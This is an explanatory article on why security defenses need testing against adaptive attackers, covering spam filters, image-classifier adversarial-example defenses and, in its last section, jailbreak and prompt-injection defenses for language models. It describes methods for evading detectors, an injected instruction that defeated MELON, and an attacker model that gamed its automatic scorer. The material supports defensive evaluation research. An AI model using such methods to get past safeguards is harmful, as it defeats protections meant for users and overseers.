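# Testing Defenses Against Fixed and Adaptive Attackers

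## What is the difference between a fixed and an adaptive attacker?

In computer security, a defense is any measure meant to stop an attack. Examples include a spam filter, training that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and a code change that removes a flaw from a program. People who build defenses test them by attacking them, and they usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed or of the attacker's goals that are achieved. How informative this rate is depends on how the attacks were produced. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make learned systems fail, have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Engineers who use AI systems to repair vulnerable software now face it too.

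Suppose a company tests a new mail filter on 100 spam messages from its archive. The filter blocks all 100, so the attack success rate is zero. The next day a sender finds that the filter has rejected his advertisement. He changes "free pills" to "complimentary tablets" and fails again. He adds a paragraph about gardening, tries a few more variants, and gets the message through on the sixth attempt. The filter has not changed since the test, and the measured rate was correct for the 100 archived messages.

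Those 100 messages are a fixed attack set because the tester chose them beforehand and did not change them in response to the defense. The sender is an adaptive attacker. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the particular defense, using knowledge of its design, feedback from it, or both. The sender had only feedback from the filter. Someone with a copy of the filter's word list might have written a message that passed on the first try, and that would also be an adaptive attack.

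"Adaptive" therefore describes how an attack relates to one defense, and an attack can stop being adaptive when the target changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reserve the word for attacks designed for the defense under test. They complain that researchers often take an attack that beat an older defense, run it unchanged against a new one, and call the result an adaptive evaluation.

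### Four things a test may hold fixed

A test can fix the inputs, the attack algorithm, the budget or the attacker's knowledge of the defense, and it can fix some of these while letting the others vary.

Replaying the archive of spam fixes the inputs. Running a search program against the filter instead produces new inputs each time, and these depend on the filter's verdicts, but the search procedure itself may still have been written for a different target. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn against relying on such procedures in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Existing attacks, at their default settings, were tuned against earlier defenses and may fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with its strength. Their example concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Many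 attacks on image classifiers find such inputs by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the model's error. Some defenses distort the gradient without removing the images that the model misclassifies. The standard attack then fails to find those images, but an attacker who understands the defense can recover the direction by sending queries and observing the model's outputs.

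The budget covers the queries, computation, time or money that the attacker may use. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) varies it systematically by counting the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to produce a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. All the attacks come from three published families, and the paper lists the lack of attacks that optimize against a defense among its limitations. A large budget does not make a test adaptive, because more computation may help very little if the method is unsuitable.

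The effect of an attacker's knowledge is easiest to see in an experiment from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). One target was MELON, a defense against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a language model reads divert it from the user's task. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy request to summarize the material. If the second run triggers the same actions as the first, the actions presumably came from the material, and MELON flags it. An automated search with no information about this design succeeded in 76% of cases. Given full knowledge of the design, the search soon found a conditional instruction that told any system merely summarizing the text to ignore the rest, which kept the second run from triggering the same actions and raised the success rate to 95%.

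An attacker with white-box access can inspect everything inside the system, including its structure, parameters and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include numerical scores or just the final answer. The spam sender had the most limited form of black-box access, receiving only a yes or a no for each message.

Some recent work states which kind of attacker it tests against. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), which studies combinations of jailbreak defenses, requires every figure it reports to come from an attacker who knows the defense, and it identifies the one defense for which an adaptive attack exceeded its budget.

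### The best permitted attack

No defense withstands an attacker who can do anything. For example, someone who can log in to the mail server doesn't need to fool the filter. A test of a defense therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute.

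With a threat model in hand the difference between the two kinds of test takes a few symbols. Let $x$ be one of the attacker's goals, such as getting a particular advertisement delivered. Let $A(x)$ be the set of all attacks towards that goal that the threat model permits, and let $S_D(a)$ equal 1 if attack $a$ succeeds against defense $D$ and 0 if it fails. The vulnerability of the defense is then

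$$V(D) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a \in A(x)} S_D(a)\right],$$

the average over goals of the best result that any permitted attack achieves, or in plain words the share of goals that the best permitted attacker reaches. A test with a chosen set of attacks $F(x)$, which is only a part of $A(x)$, measures

$$V_F(D) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a \in F(x)} S_D(a)\right] \le V(D).$$

The inequality holds because the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. For the mail filter, $F(x)$ contained one archived wording per advertisement, and $V_F$ was 0. If patient senders rework all 100 advertisements and get 37 delivered, then the best attacker reaches at least 37% of these goals. A more patient sender may raise this lower bound, which holds as long as the filter stays the same.

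Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same argument for image classifiers, using the model's error in place of success and small changes to an image as the permitted attacks. In ordinary machine learning, they note, the error on a random sample of unseen data is an unbiased estimate of the error in general, whereas a test with one chosen attacker is biased toward making the defense look too good. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. A low measured risk may mean that few successful attacks exist or that the chosen attacker is bad at finding them, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

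Testing on more data from the same source does not show how a defense would fare against an adaptive attacker. For systems with discrete verdicts, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) shows that the attack success rate converges to the true vulnerability with respect to a fixed family of attacks. With 100,000 archived messages, the company would know very precisely how its filter handles archived messages, but not how it handles attacks designed to evade it. Testing on random inputs has a related weakness. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker can search for it instead of trying inputs at random.

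### Spam filtering as a game

The maximum usually can't be found, because the set of permitted attacks is far too large to search. An early study, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), picked a case simple enough to compute. It described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who modifies messages at a cost. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail and blocks a message if its total score passes a threshold. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words. Each word cost one unit and a delivered message was worth twenty, so the spammer would add at most twenty words, starting with those most typical of legitimate mail.

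The collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their original form. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when he could only replace words with synonyms, so the filter's vulnerability depends on the threat model.

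Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter that anticipated the spammer's best move, and against the added words it missed only 93. The spammer in this test was still optimizing against the first filter, as one of the paper's stated assumptions requires. By the definitions above, the attack was adapted to the first filter, so the result doesn't show that the second would recover nearly as well against an attack adapted to it. The paper also runs further rounds, with the spammer learning a fresh approximation of the latest filter after each one. In the word-adding version, the two sides never settled, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values.

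The spammer in this model also knows every parameter of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter first. They found efficient methods for reverse engineering simple filters and demonstrated them on real spam data.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

The convention of assuming that the attacker has full knowledge comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. By the secret he meant the material part of the system, such as its tables, codebooks and devices, and not the key. Too many people would have to carry this material into battle for it to stay secret. *Kerckhoffs'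 Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which security depends only on the choice of keys and everything else is treated as public. It also quotes a shorter version by the mathematician Claude Shannon, "the enemy knows the system."

The principle still allows a learned defense to keep some things secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace a secret easily after a leak and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for every input meet both requirements. If the defense instead adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that in any convincing threat model, the attacker must at least know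 the model's architecture and training algorithm and be allowed to send queries.

Critics can fairly object that real attackers often know less than this and have limited resources, so a test with a fully informed attacker overstates the danger. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued similarly that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, since battlefield orders soon lose their value. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. The second point also applies to modern defenses, where the first attacker may work for weeks on a method that others can then copy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defense is no more robust if attacks on it take ten seconds to generate instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that requiring a lot of computation can protect a system,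 as it does in cryptography, but they do not count a few days of computing on ordinary hardware as such protection.

A company may still reasonably want to know what an uninformed attacker could do in an afternoon. It should then state those limits in its threat model and claim that its defense works only against such attackers. A defense that resists every white-box attacker also resists every black-box attacker, but the reverse is not always true.

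### Proving an attack and proving a defense

A single advertisement getting past the filter proves that an attack works, but no number of rejected ones can prove that the defense works, because that claim covers every attack in $A(x)$, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

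A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defense if the testers tried hard and aimed at its likely weak points. Many image defenses have been broken, so it makes sense to check both. Testers should also judge a defense by what its builders claim. If the builders of an image defense claim only that it resists changes up to a certain size, an attacker who makes larger changes has learned something useful about the defense but has not refuted the claim.

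For some models, researchers can prove mathematically that no permitted change to a given input will cause an error. These proofs give an upper bound on vulnerability, whereas attacks can give only a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover only a specific list of inputs.

### Patches as defenses

The same distinction applies to software repair. For example, a program that opens image files reserves memory for width times height pixels, using the dimensions given at the top of the file, and then copies in however many pixels the file contains. A researcher sends in a file that gives its width as zero. The program reserves no memory, copies the pixels anyway, and overwrites whatever is next in memory. The researcher's file is a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates a vulnerability. The maintainer, or an AI system working for the maintainer, writes a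 patch, a change to the code meant to remove the vulnerability. The patch makes the program refuse any file with a width of zero.

The proof of concept now fails, so the patch passes a test that replays it. That test uses a fixed attack set with only one attack. An attacker who reads the patch sees that it checks only the width and sends a file with a height of zero, which overruns the memory as before. That file is a bypass, an attack that exploits the same vulnerability after a patch has stopped the original proof of concept. A sound patch would compare the number of pixels in the file with the space reserved for them.

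Two standard tools can help a tester go beyond the original file. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail, and Nasr and colleagues cite it as one of the few areas of security where simple search finds attacks without much human ingenuity. A sanitizer is code compiled into the program that reports memory errors and similar faults as they occur. It helps because a program that overwrites a few bytes of its own memory often keeps running, so a tester who waits for a crash would miss the fault. A fuzzer might well find the file with zero height, though the attacker who read the patch needed only one attempt. Most fuzzers generate their inputs by a general procedure that doesn't depend on what the patch changed, so in the terms used above, the inputs vary while the algorithm and the attacker's knowledge stay fixed.

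## How did adaptive attackers break the defenses of image classifiers?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers ran new attacks on 33 published defenses for image classifiers, in four rounds. Each defense had seemed to work in its original experiments, but the claims of only two survived the new attacks. Both were forms of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself. Nicholas Carlini, first at the University of California, Berkeley, and later at Google, took part in all four rounds. He and his co-authors released their attack code each time so others could check the results.

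Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labeled images. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, such as trucks and frogs, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of test images the model still labels correctly after the attacker alters them.

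### Following the slope

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image, making each pixel lighter or darker as the gradient indicates. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one small step:

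$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The threat model allows each pixel to move at most $\varepsilon$ from its original value, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls back any pixel that has moved further. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, many papers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.031, or 8 of 256 brightness levels, a change people rarely notice.

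The method needs a usable slope, because the image stays where it is if the gradient is zero.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, set out to make the gradients small. Their method, defensive distillation, adds a constant $T$, the temperature, to the softmax function:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

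where $z_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$. A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The developer trains a network at a high temperature and has it relabel the training images with its own probabilities, so that a badly written 7 might count as 60% a seven and 40% a one. A second network of the same shape then learns from these softer labels, again at the high temperature. In use, the temperature goes back to 1.

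Papernot and colleagues tested the defense against one attack, which some of them had developed earlier. The attack uses gradients to find the most influential pixels and changes each of them strongly, up to 112 of the 784 in an MNIST image. They took 100 images and tried to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes. At a temperature of 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The gradients had shrunk by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign that the model had become smoother. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in a single step.

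In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that three small changes to a standard attack made the defended network put 96.4% of MNIST images in the class the attacker chose. The attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The main change was to scale the logits back down before the softmax.

This works because the softmax divides every logit by 100 during training, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger in order to give confident answers. When the network is in use, the softmax no longer divides the logits, but they stay large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the combined size of the logits at 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With only two classes, the slope of the softmax output is $p(1-p)$,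 where $p$ is the probability of the leading class. If the leading logit is ahead by 6, the slope is about 0.0025, and an attack can follow it. If it is ahead by 600, the slope is about $10^{-260}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing all the logits by 100 would restore the slope without changing any classification, because the largest logit would still be the largest.

Carlini and Wagner's new attack avoids the softmax altogether. To turn image $x$ into an image $x'$ that the model assigns to class $t$, it minimizes

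$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the logit of the target class, $Z(x')_t$, with the highest logit among the other classes, and stops decreasing once the target leads by $\kappa$. A search finds the constant $c$ that balances the two.

The attack succeeded every time against distilled networks on both collections, whether the researchers measured the change by the number of altered pixels, the overall distance or the largest change to any pixel. On MNIST, it altered 19 pixels on average when the target class was chosen at random, compared with 16 on an undefended network. Both are far below the 112 pixels that Papernot and colleagues had allowed their own attacker.

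Carlini and Wagner also repeated the original temperature experiment. The old attack again failed more often as the temperature rose, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the new attack could find had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had therefore only made one family of attacks malfunction more. Their explanation is incomplete, because the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they rescaled the logits, and they say they do not know why.

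### Ten detectors

Since nobody had managed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They tried each detector against an attacker who was unaware of it, one who knew all its parameters, and, where it made sense, one who knew only its type and how it was trained.

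Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their builders believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. The original tests had often relied on the fast gradient sign method, whose inventors designed it for speed, or on the pixel-picking attack from the distillation paper. One detector, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the examples these attacks produced. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples from their own attack and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

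Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, whose images have border pixels that are nearly always exactly zero. The usual attacks leave faint traces there, so a statistical test could tell altered digits from real ones very well. The test found no difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank borders.

An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". This class scores highest exactly when the detector would flag the image, so an ordinary attack on the merged function produces images that fool both. One detector had caught 98% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. The attack on the merged function evaded it every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than in attacks on an unprotected model.

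The hardest of the ten detectors to beat switches off random parts of the network, classifies the image 30 times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of tampering. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the merged function, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Had they stopped there, they would have reported that it passed an adaptive test. They traced the attack's failure to the detector's uncertainty score, which gave the search no usable slope. They then dropped the merged function and looked for images that many random versions of the network would all assign to the same wrong class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes about five times larger than usual on CIFAR-10, though these were still invisible, and on MNIST the changes were almost noticeable. Carlini and Wagner count this detector as the only one of the ten that they did not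 completely break.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 many researchers were testing against strong iterative attacks, and a new group of defenses appeared to resist them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of these defenses, from papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference in the field. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concludes that seven of the defenses relied on a design that spoils the gradient. The attacks in the paper broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

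"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defense can disrupt the gradient that attackers follow. The defense may include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, and the paper calls the result shattered gradients. It may act at random, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. Or it may feed its output back through a network many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

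Thermometer encoding is one of the rounding defenses. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of digits, one per threshold, where a one means the brightness exceeds that threshold and a zero means it doesn't. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.68 exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. If an attacker raises it to 0.69, the code stays the same, so the gradient is zero. If the attacker raises it to 0.71, which is within the usual limit of 0.031 on changes to a pixel, the seventh digit becomes a one and the network receives a different input. The attacker can therefore still reach harmful inputs, but can't use the gradient to find them.

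The inventors of the encoding saw this difficulty and built a gradient attack specifically for the codes. Under that attack, a model with the encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they also trained the model on examples the attack produced, accuracy rose to 80%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a technique that they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A network runs forward to compute its answer and backward to compute the gradient. In the forward direction they kept the real encoding. In the backward direction they replaced each digit with a smooth stand-in,

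$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1),$$

where $x$ is the brightness and $k/l$ the $k$-th of $l$ thresholds. For the pixel of 0.68, the first six entries are now 0.58, 0.48 and so on down to 0.08, and each of them rises as the pixel gets lighter. The slope that results is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. At half the permitted change it was already down to 1%.

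The accuracy of the model with the extra training fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without any encoding gives about 50% at the same limit, so the encoding had made the model worse. Its developers had trained it on their weaker attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. Their own results had already shown that adversarial examples copied from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. The white-box attack should have been the stronger of the two, so it must have been missing examples.

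When a defense is random, the attacker averages. One ImageNet defense resized each picture by a random amount and padded it with blank pixels before classifying it. Its authors attacked a small set of fixed resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy on the images that the model had originally classified correctly, and dismissed an attack on the whole range as "computationally impossible". But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

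$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

where $t$ is a random resizing and $f$ the classifier. An attacker can therefore draw a handful of resizings at each step, average their gradients and move in that direction. This method, Expectation over Transformation, brought accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

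PixelDefend repeatedly adjusts an image towards what a second network considers a likely picture and then classifies the result. The PixelDefend paper argued that no one could usefully compute a gradient through such a long calculation. Since the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treated the cleaning step on the backward pass as if it did nothing. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defense they only partly broke, works on a similar principle, and the same method succeeded against it 45% of the time.

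### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

A defender could now reply that the field had learned its lesson. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no papers on defenses included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on every one they had chosen. They reduced the claimed robustness of all thirteen. All the authors whom they contacted acknowledged that the attacks worked, except for one group that did not reply. Some of the results:

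| Defense | Earlier result | After the new attack | What the attackers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% accuracy | 0% | Averaged the slope over 20,000 nearby points |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | The same |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% | Removed a numerically unstable step and restarted the search several times |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% accuracy | under 0.5% | Steered the image directly towards each class's reference point |
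| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Imitated the scores of an ordinary image |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defenses. Many of the original testers had reused old "adaptive" attacks unchanged, and had also stopped too early, pursued the wrong objective or attacked only part of the defense.

k-Winners-Take-All shows what stopping early can do. It sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero, so that the tiniest change to the image makes the outputs jump, and its inventors meant this to ruin the gradient. They ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. For a test that needed no gradient, they borrowed adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues answer that borrowed examples usually succeed less than half the time, so such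 a test can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robustness. An attacker who queries the model itself can learn far more. Plotting the loss around a single image revealed a landscape of small flat steps, and averaging over many nearby points smoothed them out.

The Odds are Odd made a subtler mistake. Its detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's scores change. The scores of adversarial examples tend to change more, either because the examples lie close to the border between two classes or because the model is unusually confident about them. The paper's own attack accounted for the noise by averaging over it, but it still aimed to maximize the loss. That produces the excessive confidence that the detector is designed to catch, so even a perfect search would have ended in detectable images. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and altered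 the attacked image until its logits matched those of the ordinary image. The detector caught 17% of these examples. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, which is below the rate at which it flags ordinary images by mistake.

Some tests did not run the attack against the whole system. One defense compresses an image and reconstructs it before classification. Its inventors generated adversarial examples for an unprotected model and showed that compression made them harmless. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the gradient calculation, a standard attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed for an unprotected model.

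Complexity also misled testers. One defense combined three networks and four scoring terms, and it resisted the usual attacks. But only one of the four terms mattered, and attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%. Because of its randomness, the defense also misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could have submitted the same image repeatedly until the defense misclassified it.

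Sometimes a defense's published results were enough to show that its evaluation was flawed. The paper on the error-correcting defense reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5, and it presented the curve of accuracy against perturbation size as evidence that the model's gradients were sound. But an attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and a model choosing among ten equally common classes would then be right only about 10% of the time. The paper's attack had therefore failed to find adversarial examples that anyone could construct by hand.

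Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the tests did not support the reported numbers, not that the ideas behind these defenses are worthless. They also conclude that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### What held up

Adversarial training came through the 2018 study with its claims intact. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimize the average loss on the training images. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimize the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

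$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\delta$ is the attacker's change, which may alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum corresponds to the best permitted attack in the definition of vulnerability above. The developer approximates it by running PGD from a random starting point. Each round of training attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. The next round attacks the adjusted model, so the attacks change along with the defense.

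Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a model trained in this way on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.031. They reduced its accuracy to 47%, which was no lower than Madry and colleagues had claimed. The only other defense in the study that matched its claimed accuracy was a variant that trains on attacks generated against an earlier model. Its developers had claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual limit on pixel changes, where the original method keeps over 70%.

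The protection from adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All, when combined with adversarial training, were both less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training couldn't find the examples that fooled the model. Madry and colleagues argued that a model that resists PGD should resist every attack that relies on gradients, as long as the changes to the image stay within the limit used in training. They called this class of attacks "in some sense, universal" for current practice. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several later studies in which adversarially trained models resisted mainly the types of attack they had trained on.

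Madry and colleagues trained their MNIST model to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the model should be expected to do badly on larger ones. Retraining it for larger changes did not work, though people can easily see changes of that size. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a whole attack, and in 2018 it was still hard to apply to datasets as large as ImageNet.

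### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the tests had failed because of poor settings, such as too few steps or only one starting point. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and dataset, so the tester doesn't have to choose them. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that need no tuning. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, not its gradients.

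An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images, and 25 of those images are the same. The model's accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 25% against both. Combining attacks helps only if they differ. One of the thirteen defenses above had faced many attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues note that three of those attacks were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. Some of Croce and Hein's four attacks failed badly on certain models, but at least one always worked well.

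*RobustBench* uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models on a public leaderboard, and reports that the suite lowered almost all the accuracy figures in the original publications. A shared test lets readers compare defenses whose authors would otherwise each have chosen their own attack, and it means attackers don't have to break every weak defense by hand. The organizers also restrict which models they admit, to keep out defenses that only disable gradient attacks.

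Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, a data-extraction exercise, contains a copy of a RobustBench table from about 2024. The top model, trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images, classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and 71.07% under AutoAttack. The table appears to be for CIFAR-10 at roughly the limit used in 2018, when adversarial training reached 47%. If so, robustness had improved a good deal, though the top model still misclassified more than a quarter of the images under attack. Newer models have probably done better.

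AutoAttack generates new images for every model, but its four algorithms, its budget and its knowledge of the defense stay the same. A developer can run it repeatedly and keep whichever version of the model scores best. Some of the improvement may then come from changes that happen to obstruct those four algorithms, which the organizers of RobustBench call overadaptation. Their leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated by any method, and a warning where AutoAttack's result looks unreliable. They also ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. In Carlini's copy of the leaderboard, the top model has 71.07% in both columns. People could have tried to beat AutoAttack's result and failed, or nobody could have tried very hard.

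*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to assemble the attack suite, with AutoAttack's components as building blocks. This search may find stronger combinations than people would choose by hand, but it can't find an attack that ignores a cleaning step on the backward pass unless someone has included that technique among the blocks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compare the final adaptive attack on a defense to the test data in ordinary machine learning. If the developer changes the defense after seeing the result, the attacker has to start again with the new version.

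## Do defenses for language models hold up when the attacker adapts?

When researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, many went back to testing with fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that a typical evaluation either replayed a published list of jailbreaks or prompt injections that had worked on an earlier model, or ran a generic attack program on a small budget. They took twelve published defenses, chose an attack for each, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

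The methods that broke the image defenses work poorly on text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly lighter but cannot change a word by a tiny amount, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try next. The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), improves a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) by trying many replacements at each step and keeping the best. In its standard form, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to produce 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still consider such attacks unreliable and used one against only one defense. However, people can write attacks on language models by hand, which they could hardly do with pixels.

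### Propose, score, select, update

All the attacks in the study follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method for generating the next batch. The spam sender who kept rewording his advertisement followed these steps by hand.

A language model wrote the attacks against most of the prompt-injection defenses, eight at a time, using the attacker's goal and a sample of earlier attempts with their results. A second model graded the target's response to each attack from 1 to 10. These grades distinguished near misses from hopeless attempts. With only a yes or a no, the search would have been little better than random guessing. The program also kept good attacks of different lengths and styles, so that one early success did not crowd out other approaches. It stopped after 800 queries.

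The researchers trained the attacking model against four other defenses. It read the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense and then made five attempts per session, seeing the response and a score after each. Reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to make the better attempts more likely. The attacker failed at first against one of these defenses, Data Sentinel, so a tester who stopped early would have given that defense an excellent score. Midway through training, the attacker had a few partial successes, which it quickly refined into an attack on details specific to Data Sentinel.

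Automatic scoring can also overstate an attack's success. During the attack on a defense called StruQ, the attacking model got a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defense. Many testers use classifiers to decide whether an answer is harmful, but these are also models that an attack can fool. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

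### Four families of defense

Three of the twelve defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds a passage that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks. Another three train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection. Four more, Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, are filters, which are separate models that inspect text and block what looks like an attack.

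The remaining two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON uses a hidden second run. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the material under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the material instead.

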